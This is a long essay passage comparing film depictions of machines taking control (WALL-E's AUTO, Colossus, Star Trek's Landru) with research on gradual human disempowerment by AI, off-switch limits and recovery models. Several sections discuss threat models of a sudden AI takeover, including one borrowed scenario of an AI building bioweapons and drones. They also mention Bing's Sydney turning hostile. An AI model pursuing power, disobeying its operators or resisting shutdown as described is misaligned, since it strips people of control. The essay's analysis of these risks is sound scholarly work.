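More recent interviews give a better idea of how people use films when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

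The bad futures the students described were vivid and came largely from films, with *The Terminator* often first. About a third of the students at some point just gave a title and assumed the interviewer would understand. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" The good futures had better hospitals and schools but hardly any detail. The students mostly didn't expect the films to come true, though they thought milder versions of the problems might.

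One student did mention *WALL-E*, while describing a future in which AI does everything and "we won't be useful anymore". She said people need to feel that they are doing something, not "sitting at home all day like in WALL-E". She took the point from the film that writers on enfeeblement want readers to take, and she didn't bring up the autopilot or the secret order. She is only one person, but her comments show that viewers don't always misread the film.

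Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group, so they can't show that films caused the imbalance between vivid bad futures and vague good ones. A disaster may simply be easier to describe than a well-run health service. Their interviews do support the narrower claim that a film can supply the example someone uses even when it doesn't supply their forecast. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about availability, but he also expects the easily recalled example to raise people's estimates, which the interviews don't measure.

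None of these studies isolates the effect of a story about slow disempowerment. Carpenter and Young asked about weapons, and Hoes and Gilardi asked about catastrophe. *Robot and Frank* is about comfortable reliance on a machine, but the questions afterwards were about using one. The closest study may be *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 respondents. It reports that concern about AI rises more readily when messages are about lost jobs, unstable relationships and mental health than when they are about extinction. Some of those harms would be early steps in a slow loss of skill or influence. However, the paper comes from people who work in advocacy and campaigning. A message that raises concern may also still mislead readers about the danger.

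### An experiment on the citation itself

The dispute about *WALL-E* is mostly a dispute about a half-sentence added to an argument, and an experiment could test exactly that. Researchers would write one passage arguing that firms which keep human staff lose to firms that use AI, until nobody knows how to run things without it. A third of the participants would read the passage with a brief comparison to *WALL-E* at the end. Another third would read it with an equally brief comparison to the hand-loom weavers who lost their trade to factories, and the rest would read it with no comparison. (The 2023 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues uses looms in its main argument, so a passage based on it would have to leave them out of the shared text.)

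Everyone would then take a test of what the passage had argued. This avoids the problem of marking forecasts, because the passage settles which answers are right even if its prediction turns out to be wrong. Some of the wrong answers should come from the film:

| Question about the passage | Correct answer | Answer borrowed from *WALL-E* |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings about the loss of control? | Many firms competing with one another | One giant corporation |
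| Does a machine have to disobey anyone? | No | Yes, it locks up the captain |
| Would switching off one machine give people control again? | No | Yes |

The *WALL-E* reference would have distorted the argument if its group chose the borrowed answers more often than the group with no comparison, and helped if its group gave more correct answers. The weavers comparison shows whether any trouble comes from fiction in particular or from vivid comparisons in general, since a historical case can also mislead. For example, readers might decide that the passage was only about unemployment.

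Researchers should repeat the test after two weeks, when readers may have forgotten whether an idea came from the passage or the film. They would also need to ask people to name dangers of AI before the test questions suggest any, and to record separately how likely people think the outcome is. The film could make someone understand the argument better but believe it less, which a writer who wants to be understood should count as a success.

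A half-sentence will probably have a small effect, so the experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. A difference of 0.2 needs 392 people in each group. A difference of 0.1 needs 1,568, or about 4,700 in all three, which is close to the size of Hoes and Gilardi's last experiment. More people would have to start, since some won't come back after two weeks.

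Questions about whether participants have seen *WALL-E* should come last, because Carpenter and Young found that asking about films first can change frequent viewers' answers. Participants who don't know the film would then serve as a check. Its title can't remind them of an autopilot, so if they choose the borrowed answers as often as everyone else, the mistakes must have another source, such as other films or a badly written passage.

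## One ruling machine or many competing institutions

In most films about people losing control to machines, a single machine takes over. In the warning about gradual disempowerment, firms, ministries and households each hand work to AI for their own reasons, and the loss of control results from their combined choices. Anyone who pictures AUTO or Colossus while reading that warning will look for a single culprit that it doesn't describe. Some other arguments about AI do involve a single ruling machine, so the idea isn't purely an invention of screenwriters.

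### Why the machine has a face

An audience needs someone to watch. Unlike a villain, a labour market has no face or voice to show viewers where the danger is, no motive to help them guess what it will do next, and no location for the hero to go to in the last act.

AUTO, the autopilot in *WALL-E*, is a ship's wheel with a single red eye. It has an order to carry out, and it hangs on the bridge, where the captain can grab it. *Human crisis*, an essay on an Emory University course blog, describes AUTO emerging from darkness in the centre of the frame as the camera zooms in, and later filling a third of the picture when it confronts the captain. The film's director, Andrew Stanton, could have spread the steering software through every door and chair on the ship, which would have been more like real automation but would have left the captain with nothing to wrestle with.

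Colossus is a computer complex with no body, so the film gives it a voice and has it argue with its designer, Forbin. Landru appears to the citizens as a projected image of the man who programmed it. If six thousand years of schooling, custom and law had made those citizens placid instead, Kirk would have had nobody to out-argue within the episode.

The evil computer is a cliché, and No Film School's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?* advises screenwriters to avoid "a big computer-based baddie" and consider a subject such as corporate greed, with the technology as a metaphor. In an article for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Paula Murphy describes the rogue AI in the film *Atlas* as a very traditional villain whom the heroes must destroy. People's practical and emotional ties to friendlier machines make poor villains because they are, in her words, "far more difficult to capture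 or destroy", but she suspects that for the same reason they could be a far greater threat.

Stories about disempowerment don't need a single ruling machine, and Forster's nearly does without one. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, notes that Samuel Butler imagined people coming to depend on machines over tens of thousands of years, and barely touched on the idea that the machines would become conscious. *The Skynet Fallacy*, a newsletter essay, argues that there are too few such stories. Its examples of what is missing are ordinary, such as a bank customer who is refused a loan and told only that "the system decided".

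### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control without a villain. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people at all, even imperfectly. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But they think it may matter even more that these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe and repeat them, so an institution that does too much harm to the people it depends on weakens itself.

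Every large society so far has depended on people to run it, so the effects of this dependence are easy to miss. The argument is that AI could remove it. Once a machine can do a job better and more cheaply than a person, an institution that keeps the person spends more for worse work and falls behind competitors that use the machine. The institutions would carry on, but they would have less reason to look after people, and people would have lost most of their power to make them do so.

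The economy depends on people for both labour and spending. Payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. These shares overlap because GDP can be measured as either income or spending, and much of the spending comes out of wages. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and a barista worked to supply it, and because somebody paid her for her own work. If AI did all of these jobs, including hers, she would lose her wages and, with them, most of her influence over what firms produce.

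Earlier machines didn't do this because each took over a narrow task. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves someone to decide which sum is worth doing, and AI may take over that decision too. Kulveit and colleagues list several pressures on firms to let it:

- A firm whose staff check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets its AI decide.
- A trained AI can work without rest, and making another one costs only computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.
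- Employers of people must meet minimum wages, safety rules and social security payments, and AI comes with few equivalents.
- When people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it and firms stop paying for the training, so human workers get worse at it before the machine is even ready.

In the last case, people become enfeebled because they expect to lose influence, and then lose it sooner.

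*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and the AI has shifted their output away from what people would have valued, important work can go wrong while humans are still credited with it.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

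People could become richer throughout this process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending directs 70 of them. Some decades later it produces 1,000 units, and people's spending directs 140. Their share has gone from

70 ÷ 100 = 70% to 140 ÷ 1,000 = 14%.

People could have twice as much as before but only a fifth of their former share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They might live on stocks, benefits or a universal basic income. Growth figures would look excellent, but more and more of the economy would consist of machines building and running other machines.

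In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. In the same example, whoever directs the other 860 units may want the land and energy that people live on. If the price of land rises tenfold while people's income doubles, they can afford only a fifth as much land as before, even if entertainment costs almost nothing. The first condition doesn't have to lead to this one, and how long comfort would last is a separate dispute.

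*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over where civilisation goes. It cautions, however, that dependence on machines doesn't necessarily produce disempowerment. A city depends completely on its water company, for example, but its residents can still vote out the officials who regulate it. An argument that dependence leads to disempowerment therefore also requires that the vote stop working.

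### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and habits that spread by copying. Harmful ideas have always spread, but they needed living people to carry them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out. If AI systems can write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates, an idea could survive without benefiting its human audience.

Their early example is Sydney, the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave itself in early 2023 when it became moody, defensive and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the reports became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. A machine can therefore pick up and repeat a cultural pattern, but the example is weak evidence that a culture could function without people, because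 people did most of the spreading when they found Sydney funny or alarming.

People may also find a loss hardest to notice in culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of income or political power, but that culture forms the preferences by which they judge culture. If AI gradually changed those preferences, people would feel only that they wanted different things. This argument is plausible but hard to test. Printing and television also changed what people wanted, so someone who worries about AI's influence has to say how a loss would differ from an ordinary change of taste.

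States depend on people for money, among other things. A government funded by income tax has reason to keep its citizens educated, productive and reasonably content, but one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to. The closest real parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from something like oil and can buy the loyalty of the groups it needs.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, uses the same comparison but asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about at least Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose citizens have little say in government, which makes it a better example of relative disempowerment than of poverty. Norway is a useful test of the theory because it has a great deal of oil and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. But it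 was already a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them, at least for some decades.

Governments also need people to enforce their orders. Rulers know that soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that restraint. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, the rules might also become so complicated that citizens would need another AI to follow them.

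### When one loss causes another

The natural reply is that people could use one institution to make up for the failures of another. If they lose their wages to AI, they can vote for a government that taxes the profits and shares out the revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the influence institutions have on each other can do harm as easily as good. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing its staff with AI could likewise spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and more public support, and then replace more staff.

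Once the government redistributes income by taxing AI and paying everyone, people depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on them for revenue. The payments can support people, but they can't restore the bargaining power people had when they were needed. Proponents of the token tax sensibly want legislators to pass it before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens, but it would have the same effect, because the government would then depend on AI for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues include taxes on AI revenue among their remedies, but expect such limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

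### What the films leave out

The plots and the argument differ most in what would count as a warning.

| | *WALL-E* | *Colossus* | "The Return of the Archons" | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes control | AUTO | A computer, which merges with its Soviet rival | A computer called Landru | Nobody in particular |
| Motive | An order from a dead executive | Peace by force | Peace by mind control | Profit, security and convenience |
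| Warning | AUTO turns on the captain | A missile launch | A planet of placid citizens | Labour's falling share of income, and laws that few people can follow |
| Remedy | A manual switch | Nothing works | An argument that makes it destroy itself | Better measurement, limits on AI, stronger democracy and international agreement |

In each film or episode, the machine eventually does something obviously bad, whereas in the argument each sign on its own looks like progress or a dull statistic. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of legislation. Someone could start collecting most of these figures now, but nobody knows what level should cause alarm, and the paper lists finding such thresholds as a research question.

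Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, explain what a search for one culprit would miss. Researchers on extinction tend to study hazards, meaning outside dangers such as an asteroid or a hostile AI. But a hazard does damage only where people are vulnerable and exposed to it, so Liu and colleagues write

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

An earthquake is the hazard, weak buildings are the vulnerability, and building them in an earthquake zone is the exposure. The formula has no units, and nobody could calculate a risk from it, but it is a useful reminder that a society can come close to collapse without any spectacular hazard if its weaknesses pile up until a small shock is enough. Their examples of such weaknesses include the world's reliance on a few staple crops and on electricity grids that a solar flare could knock out. They also observe that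 civilisations have often collapsed in slow and boring ways.

In these terms, AUTO is a hazard and the passengers' helplessness is a vulnerability. When the captain switches AUTO off, the hazard is gone, but nobody on board has learned to run a farm. Gradual disempowerment fits the formula less well because it needs no outside shock, and the competition that makes the economy grow also makes people more vulnerable.

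### Buy n Large and the arms race

Buy n Large, the company in the backstory of *WALL-E*, is closer to the disempowerment argument than AUTO, the autopilot, is. *Human crisis* describes the company as an unrestrained monopoly. No court or parliament checked its chief executive's order to AUTO, and the passengers never heard of it. The essay blames the trouble with AUTO on the people who gave it an ambiguous order, but as the essay words them, the order and AUTO's interpretation hardly differ. The essay is more convincing when it blames the company, whose economic power had become political power, which is the same shift that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

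Buy n Large, the corporation in *WALL-E*, is a monopoly, which makes it an odd illustration of an argument about competition. A firm with no rivals could afford to keep its human staff, and its chief executive could easily reverse a decision to replace them. The argument concerns firms that can't do this because they would lose customers to their competitors. Buy n Large illustrates the danger of a company that nobody can overrule, which is real but calls for a different remedy, such as breaking the company up.

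*Colossus* does begin with competition between states. The American government hands its missiles to a computer because it fears the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government has done much the same. Both act under the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues call geopolitical competition, and both remove the human officers who might have refused an order to launch. Then the machines merge, the rivalry ends, and the rest of the film is about a tyrant. The first act is therefore the best part of the film to cite for the structural argument.

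The ruling computers could also stand for companies. *ok computer*, an essay on stories about sentient machines, likens HAL and Colossus to what the writer Jaron Lanier calls "Siren Servers", corporate computers that gather information about everyone and push the risks onto other people. On this reading, a single villain is a convenient way to show a whole industry on screen. But it also allows an ending in which a hero unplugs the computer, a remedy that would not work on an industry.

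### Would people let it happen?

Readers disagreed about *Gradual Disempowerment*. As 80,000 Hours summed up the reactions, some thought it had identified an underrated problem, some thought its scenarios very unlikely, and others thought them likely but not necessarily undesirable. A detailed case for "unlikely" came in August 2026 from Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios are mostly passive while technology advances, institutions adapt to it, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. Real societies argue about a technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked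 threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and campaigners have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. The workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

Jedlička expects other people to defend AI because their living depends on it, so the likely result is a conflict between blocs. The conflict would also vary by place. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate, and the United States has preferred light regulation. Jedlička even thinks that the expectation of superhuman AI could cause a break in social life before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it frightened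 people into preventing it.

Bostrom recommended discounting scenarios that make good stories, whereas Jedlička thinks that this scenario has too little conflict to be realistic. Audiences enjoy revolts, but revolts also happen in real life. Kulveit and colleagues mostly leave out resistance like that of the programmers who die trying to disable Colossus.

The paper mentions revolt only briefly, suggesting that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Whether that is right depends on whether office work or policing is automated first. If office workers lose their jobs while the police and army are still human, the government will have to rely on forces that can refuse orders when it confronts its angriest citizens. It won't have that problem if automated policing comes first. The paper doesn't establish which order is more likely.

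Jedlička's historical cases also support him less than they seem to. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Later workers' movements won a great deal, but one of their main tactics was the strike, which works because the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios still needed them to write scripts. The central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that AI would take this kind of leverage away, so successes that relied on it can't show that people would succeed without it. People would still have a fair amount of power through their votes, property and numbers.

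The charge of determinism fits the paper better than it fits its lead author, Jan Kulveit. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he had already attacked a post by the company Mechanize for "complete technological determinism", which he said denied human agency and ignored the chance that civilisation will become better at acting deliberately. The paper ends by saying that people can still intervene. This doesn't fully answer Jedlička, who objects to how the scenario works, whatever its creators think about human freedom.

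David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also co-wrote the paper, came closer to an answer in an interview with Wiblin a year before the critique. He expects voters to resist. He predicts that every politician will promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, and that every government will find it can't keep the promise without falling behind its competitors. If 30% or 40% of people have no work and plenty of time to protest, he thinks a state that allowed as much disruption as states do today would collapse, so governments will restrict protest. Wiblin pointed out the tension in people losing their political freedom because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant.

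That version includes the conflict that Jedlička wants. It is also less certain than a smooth decline, because crowds sometimes win. Kulveit and colleagues also answer his point about different countries, arguing that a country that holds back to protect its people may become poorer and weaker than those that don't, though how much weaker is an open question. If restraint reduces a country's growth by only a small fraction, the country could probably keep it up for a long time. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly breaks out.

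### Who would own the machines?

A different objection is that most people might lose influence, but not everybody would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, points out that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. It is also hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if honest AI advisers told them what was about to happen. The notes estimate that all humans losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is strong.

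Duvenaud answers this objection with examples from history. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy had land and political connections, but it missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Neither example quite fits. The people who overtook the aristocrats were other people, so humanity as a whole lost nothing. The English crown lost its power partly through a civil war and an execution, which is closer to Jedlička's picture of history than to a gradual drift. Duvenaud has a stronger argument that owners who produce nothing and understand little of the economy can't be sure others will keep respecting their property rights, though he admits that this is one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

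The notes also include an attempt at the best version of the scenario, despite doubts about it. In this version, there are about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. The AI systems don't seek power, but they don't quite serve their users. People who hand over more to AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify it, while a cautious minority keeps a shrinking share of the economy. This is perhaps the most concrete account of how everyone could lose out, but with so many participants it would be hard to turn into a film.

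If the objection is right, a future ruled by a handful of owners is more likely than one driven by competition that no owner controls. An ordinary person might not notice much difference, since they would have lost influence either way. But wider ownership of AI companies would help a great deal against a small ruling group, and much less against uncontrolled competition. Buy n Large would also be a better illustration than its critics admit, since its chief executive decides where humanity lives.

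### Serious arguments with one machine

Many researchers fear a sudden takeover, and the single machine is part of that argument. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classifies sudden loss of control as caused by one highly capable AI, and gradual loss as the unintended result of many people and systems interacting.

The case for a sudden takeover usually begins with an AI that improves itself so fast that nothing else can match it, which is why the scenario has only one ruling machine. The case then relies on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. The instrumental convergence thesis extends Russell's point about the off switch, and holds that most goals also give a system reasons to gain power and resources. Proponents conclude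 that a superintelligent AI would seek power whatever its original goal. This argument rests on claims about AI, not on a screenwriter's need for a single villain, so only reasons to do with AI could show it to be wrong.

Chin notes that such arguments rarely spell out how the takeover would physically happen, and fills the gap by borrowing an admittedly fictitious scenario in which an AI makes bioweapons and builds drones. So fiction plays a part even here, although the argument for expecting a takeover doesn't depend on the scenario's details.

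Chin's historical comparisons show how different the two dangers are. Chin compares the sudden danger to the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop them. The gradual danger is compared to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off American share prices. The market recovered within half an hour, but its dependence on algorithms had developed over years. The coup is an imperfect match for a lone AI, since generals need thousands of soldiers to obey them. An AI would need a substitute for those soldiers, such as machines that already ran the army.

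Gradual disempowerment could make a later AI takeover easier, because each office and barracks that came to run on AI would leave a hostile system with fewer people to overcome. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he thinks the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment, which is then cut short either because people fail to align a later AI or because of a much faster takeover. *WALL-E* has roughly this order of events. The passengers have depended on the ship for centuries by the time AUTO disobeys the captain, who is the only person aboard in any position to object.

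## The last-minute rescue and whether lost control can be regained

Most stories about a ruling machine end with its quick defeat. A hero switches it off or stops it with a logical contradiction, and people recover at once. This ending suits cinema audiences, who want the conflict settled by the end of the film, but it is a poor guide to gradual disempowerment. People who had spent decades handing work to machines would still depend on them after someone switched one off.

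### How the stories end

In *WALL-E*, the passengers of the Axiom have relied on the ship for about seven hundred years when the captain reaches the manual override. The override still works, the ship jumps home almost immediately, and nobody on board argues for staying.

In "The Return of the Archons", Captain Kirk works even faster, ending six thousand years of rule with one argument. But he also agrees to leave advisers and educators behind to help the people rebuild their society, a step that most fictional rescues leave out.

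*Star Trek* came closer to a believable recovery in "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), in which a new machine takes over Kirk's ship during a trial and attacks friendly vessels. Kirk talks this machine into shutting down too, but here the crew can take over again because they were flying the ship themselves until very recently.

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* ends without a rescue. The computer's builders gave it its own nuclear reactor and sealed it inside a mountain so that no enemy could disable it, and now they can't disable it either. The secret plan to disarm the missiles would take three years, and Colossus has been watching all along. In the sequels to the original novel, Martians stop Colossus, but they turn out to want half of the Earth's oxygen.

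These endings give very different impressions of how much warning people need. In *WALL-E* and "The Return of the Archons", people can act centuries late and lose nothing by it, while in *Colossus* it is already too late when the trouble starts, on the day the machine goes live.

The two films also differ on whether courage is enough to regain control. In WALL-E, one man standing up is enough to free everyone on the Axiom, but the programmers who defy Colossus are just as brave and it has them shot. Neither film shows the kind of courage that gradual disempowerment would call for, such as a minister refusing to automate a department while its staff still know how to run it.

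*WALL-E* is very optimistic about how much ability people would retain, since humans who have hardly ever walked settle a ruined planet, although they have robots to help. In *Colossus*, Forbin and his colleagues understand computers and missiles as well as they ever did but have no way to use what they know, which makes the story a good illustration of disempowerment without enfeeblement.

Stories in which a late rescue always works discourage people from acting early if taken as advice, because they imply that people can wait. Stories in which nothing works after the first day have the same effect, because they imply that acting is pointless. The argument about gradual disempowerment implies that recovery is possible but becomes less likely over the years.

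### Why one switch would not be enough

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since an AI only has to disrupt the things they rely on. So taking control away from a machine doesn't automatically give it back to people. Chin and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because they can't cook.

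They add that control comes in levels, and that losing a lower one doesn't necessarily mean losing a higher one. Someone who can't repair a lift can still decide where to live. This is a useful corrective to *WALL-E*, because the people on the Axiom could have governed the ship while being helpless at nearly everything else, if its computers had followed their orders.

An off switch works when people can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing something worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that these conditions often hold, but argues that they become harder to meet when many systems contribute to a problem and essential services depend on those systems. Stopping one system may leave the wider process running, and it can't reverse decisions that people or other programs have already acted on.

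Suppose a hospital uses one company's AI to read scans, another's to order drugs and a third's to schedule staff, while its insurer uses a fourth to decide which treatments to pay for. The hospital's managers have the legal right to stop using AI, but they have no practical way to do so. Switching off the scan reader would not affect the insurer's AI, and if the hospital no longer employs enough people who can read scans, it would have to turn patients away or buy the same service from somebody else.

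OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output on the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. This is valuable if the danger comes from one model in one company's research. A country whose banks, hospitals and tax office run on models from a dozen suppliers has no equivalent system, and its government would hesitate to use one if it existed.

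### What recovery would take

People would first have to notice that they had lost something. They might fail to because of what *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) calls preference inversion, in which someone prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided, and discounts or denies the loss. All three conditions have to hold, so the term doesn't cover a person who makes a sensible trade by using a calculator, knowing that her arithmetic is rusty. Many of the Axiom's passengers meet all three, and so would a public that felt no wish to take back what it had given up.

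Noticing a problem is of little use unless people can also agree on what to do. Humanity has no one who can command it as the captain commands the ship. Chin and colleagues list a group's inability to come together and choose goals among the ways it can lose control, and this can happen even when every member is well informed. Official complaint procedures may not help much either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up a formal channel for objections, appears more trustworthy as a result, and uses that trust to hand over even more decisions. Whether that happens presumably depends on how often objections succeed, since an appeals office that overturned a third of the AI's decisions would be hard to dismiss as a formality.

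People who agree still need a way to make institutions comply. Once nobody needs their work or taxes, they will have to rely on their votes, property and numbers.

They would also need to run essential systems themselves, at least for a while. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of what happens to human ability when people delegate to AI, and concluded that recovery from near-total dependence would be too slow for any institution to plan for. In the model, *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1. When people stop delegating altogether, it changes at the rate

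d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*),

where *α* is the speed of learning and *ε* = 0.01 is a small capacity to learn from scratch. People with little ability learn slowly because they have so little to build on.

Park and colleagues put the time needed for recovery at roughly 1/(*αε*). They estimated *α* as 0.013 from school mathematics scores and internet use in 15 countries. If that is a yearly rate, recovery would take about 7,700 years. But this figure assumes that learning stays as slow as it was at the start, whereas in their equation it speeds up as ability returns. Solving the equation gives the time to climb from zero to half of full capability as

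*t* = ln(102) ÷ (1.01*α*) ≈ 4.6 ÷ *α* ≈ 350 years.

Even 350 years is hard to believe for a society that still has teachers. Every child starts with no mathematics and learns a fair amount in ten years from people who know it. A trend in test scores can't show how fast people would relearn a skill they had lost. The model's result makes more sense for a skill that nobody is left to teach, which suggests that keeping some teachers and practitioners matters far more than their number implies. In the simulations, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline.

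More worryingly, delegation in the model tends to grow as long as the AI is more capable than the people using it. People who have just given up the machine are at their least capable, so going back to it looks most attractive then. Unless something prevents them from using it for years, they will probably go back long before their skills return.

Whether they can hold out depends on how much withdrawal costs. *Policy myopia* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would take so much money for so long that no institution could rationally choose it. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, and the paper leaves it as a research question. A rich city could pay for a second set of services run by people, while a poor one might have to choose between AI-run services and none.

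### Low influence and permanent loss

A society that meets none of these conditions today might meet them later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore keeps two quantities apart. One is how much influence people have at a particular time, written

*H*_agency(*t*), between 0 and 1,

where 0 means no meaningful influence and 1 means strong influence. (This *H* has nothing to do with the *H* for capability in the model by Park and colleagues.) The scale only shows a direction, since nobody has worked out how to measure a value of, say, 0.4.

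The other concerns the future. *E*_agency is the event that people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. For people who are still alive, this requires both that they have lost the influence and that no realistic way of restoring it will ever exist. If *F* is some harmful process involving AI, the chance of avoiding permanent loss is

*Q*_agency = P(*E*_agency does not happen | *F*),

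and the chance of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*_agency.

The passengers on the Axiom have an *H*_agency close to zero for centuries, but they eventually regain their influence, so the loss isn't permanent. *H*_agency is also close to zero at the end of *Colossus*. The SF Encyclopedia predicts that the computers will stay in charge, which is in effect a guess that *Q*_agency is low too. The film ends too early to show whether that guess is right.

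Even a long period without recovery doesn't show that a loss of control is permanent. To show that, someone would need a reason to think every realistic way of regaining control has closed. Greece lost the use of writing after its Bronze Age palaces fell, around 1200 BC, and regained it within about four centuries by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. An observer three hundred years after the collapse could easily have concluded that writing was gone for good.

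### Thirty per cent a decade

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the chance of recovery stays the same or shrinks. It starts with many societies that have all lost meaningful influence to AI, and assumes that any society that recovers stays recovered. In one version, each society that has not yet recovered has a 30% chance of recovering in every decade. In the other, the chance starts at 30% and halves every decade as experts retire and people forget how institutions used to work.

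| Decade | Constant chance | Still not recovered | Halving chance | Still not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 49% | 15% | 60% |
| 3 | 30% | 34% | 7.5% | 55% |
| 4 | 30% | 24% | 3.75% | 53% |
| 5 | 30% | 17% | 1.875% | 52% |
| Eventually | 30% | 0% | Almost 0% | 51% |

The figures after five decades come from multiplying the chances of failing each time:

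0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.9625 × 0.98125 ≈ 0.52.

The two versions look identical after ten years but differ in how many societies eventually recover. If the chance of recovery stays constant, all of them do, so *Q*_agency is 1 however bad things look in the meantime. If the chance keeps halving, about half never recover, and *Q*_agency is about 0.49.

A society that is still waiting after fifty years can't tell from its own history whether its chance of recovery has been constant or halving. It will certainly recover one day if the chance is constant, but it has about a 98% chance of never recovering if the chance has been halving (0.51 ÷ 0.52). To find out which is true, people would have to look at the causes, for example by counting how many engineers could still run the power grid by hand.

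Every society can eventually recover even if the chance of recovery keeps shrinking, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose the chance in each decade were 30% divided by the number of the decade, giving 30%, 15%, 10%, 7.5% and so on. These chances add up without limit, so every society eventually recovers, though about a fifth would still not have recovered after a thousand years. If the chance instead halves each decade from 30%, the chances add up to only 60%, so some societies may never recover.

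The timing of an effort matters much more in the halving version. Doubling the chance of recovery in the first decade, from 30% to 60%, would cut the share that never recovers from 51% to 29%. Doubling it in the fifth decade would cut that share only to 50%. The captain of the Axiom would get the same result no matter when he pressed the switch, which is probably the most misleading thing about his victory.

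### Societies that got out

History gives some reason to expect that people can regain lost control. Communist governments ruled Poland for more than forty years. In August 1980, strikes centred on the Gdańsk shipyard forced the government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had around ten million members. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and banned the union, but new strikes in 1988 helped push it into talks. In the partly free election of June 1989, Solidarity won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest.

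Countries have also escaped dependence on infrastructure that another country controlled. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained independence from the Soviet Union in 1991, but their electricity grids stayed tied to a system run from Moscow until February 2025, when they disconnected and joined the grid of continental Europe. The project required new lines, years of planning and another working grid to join. It cost about €1.6 billion, and the European Union paid roughly three-quarters of that.

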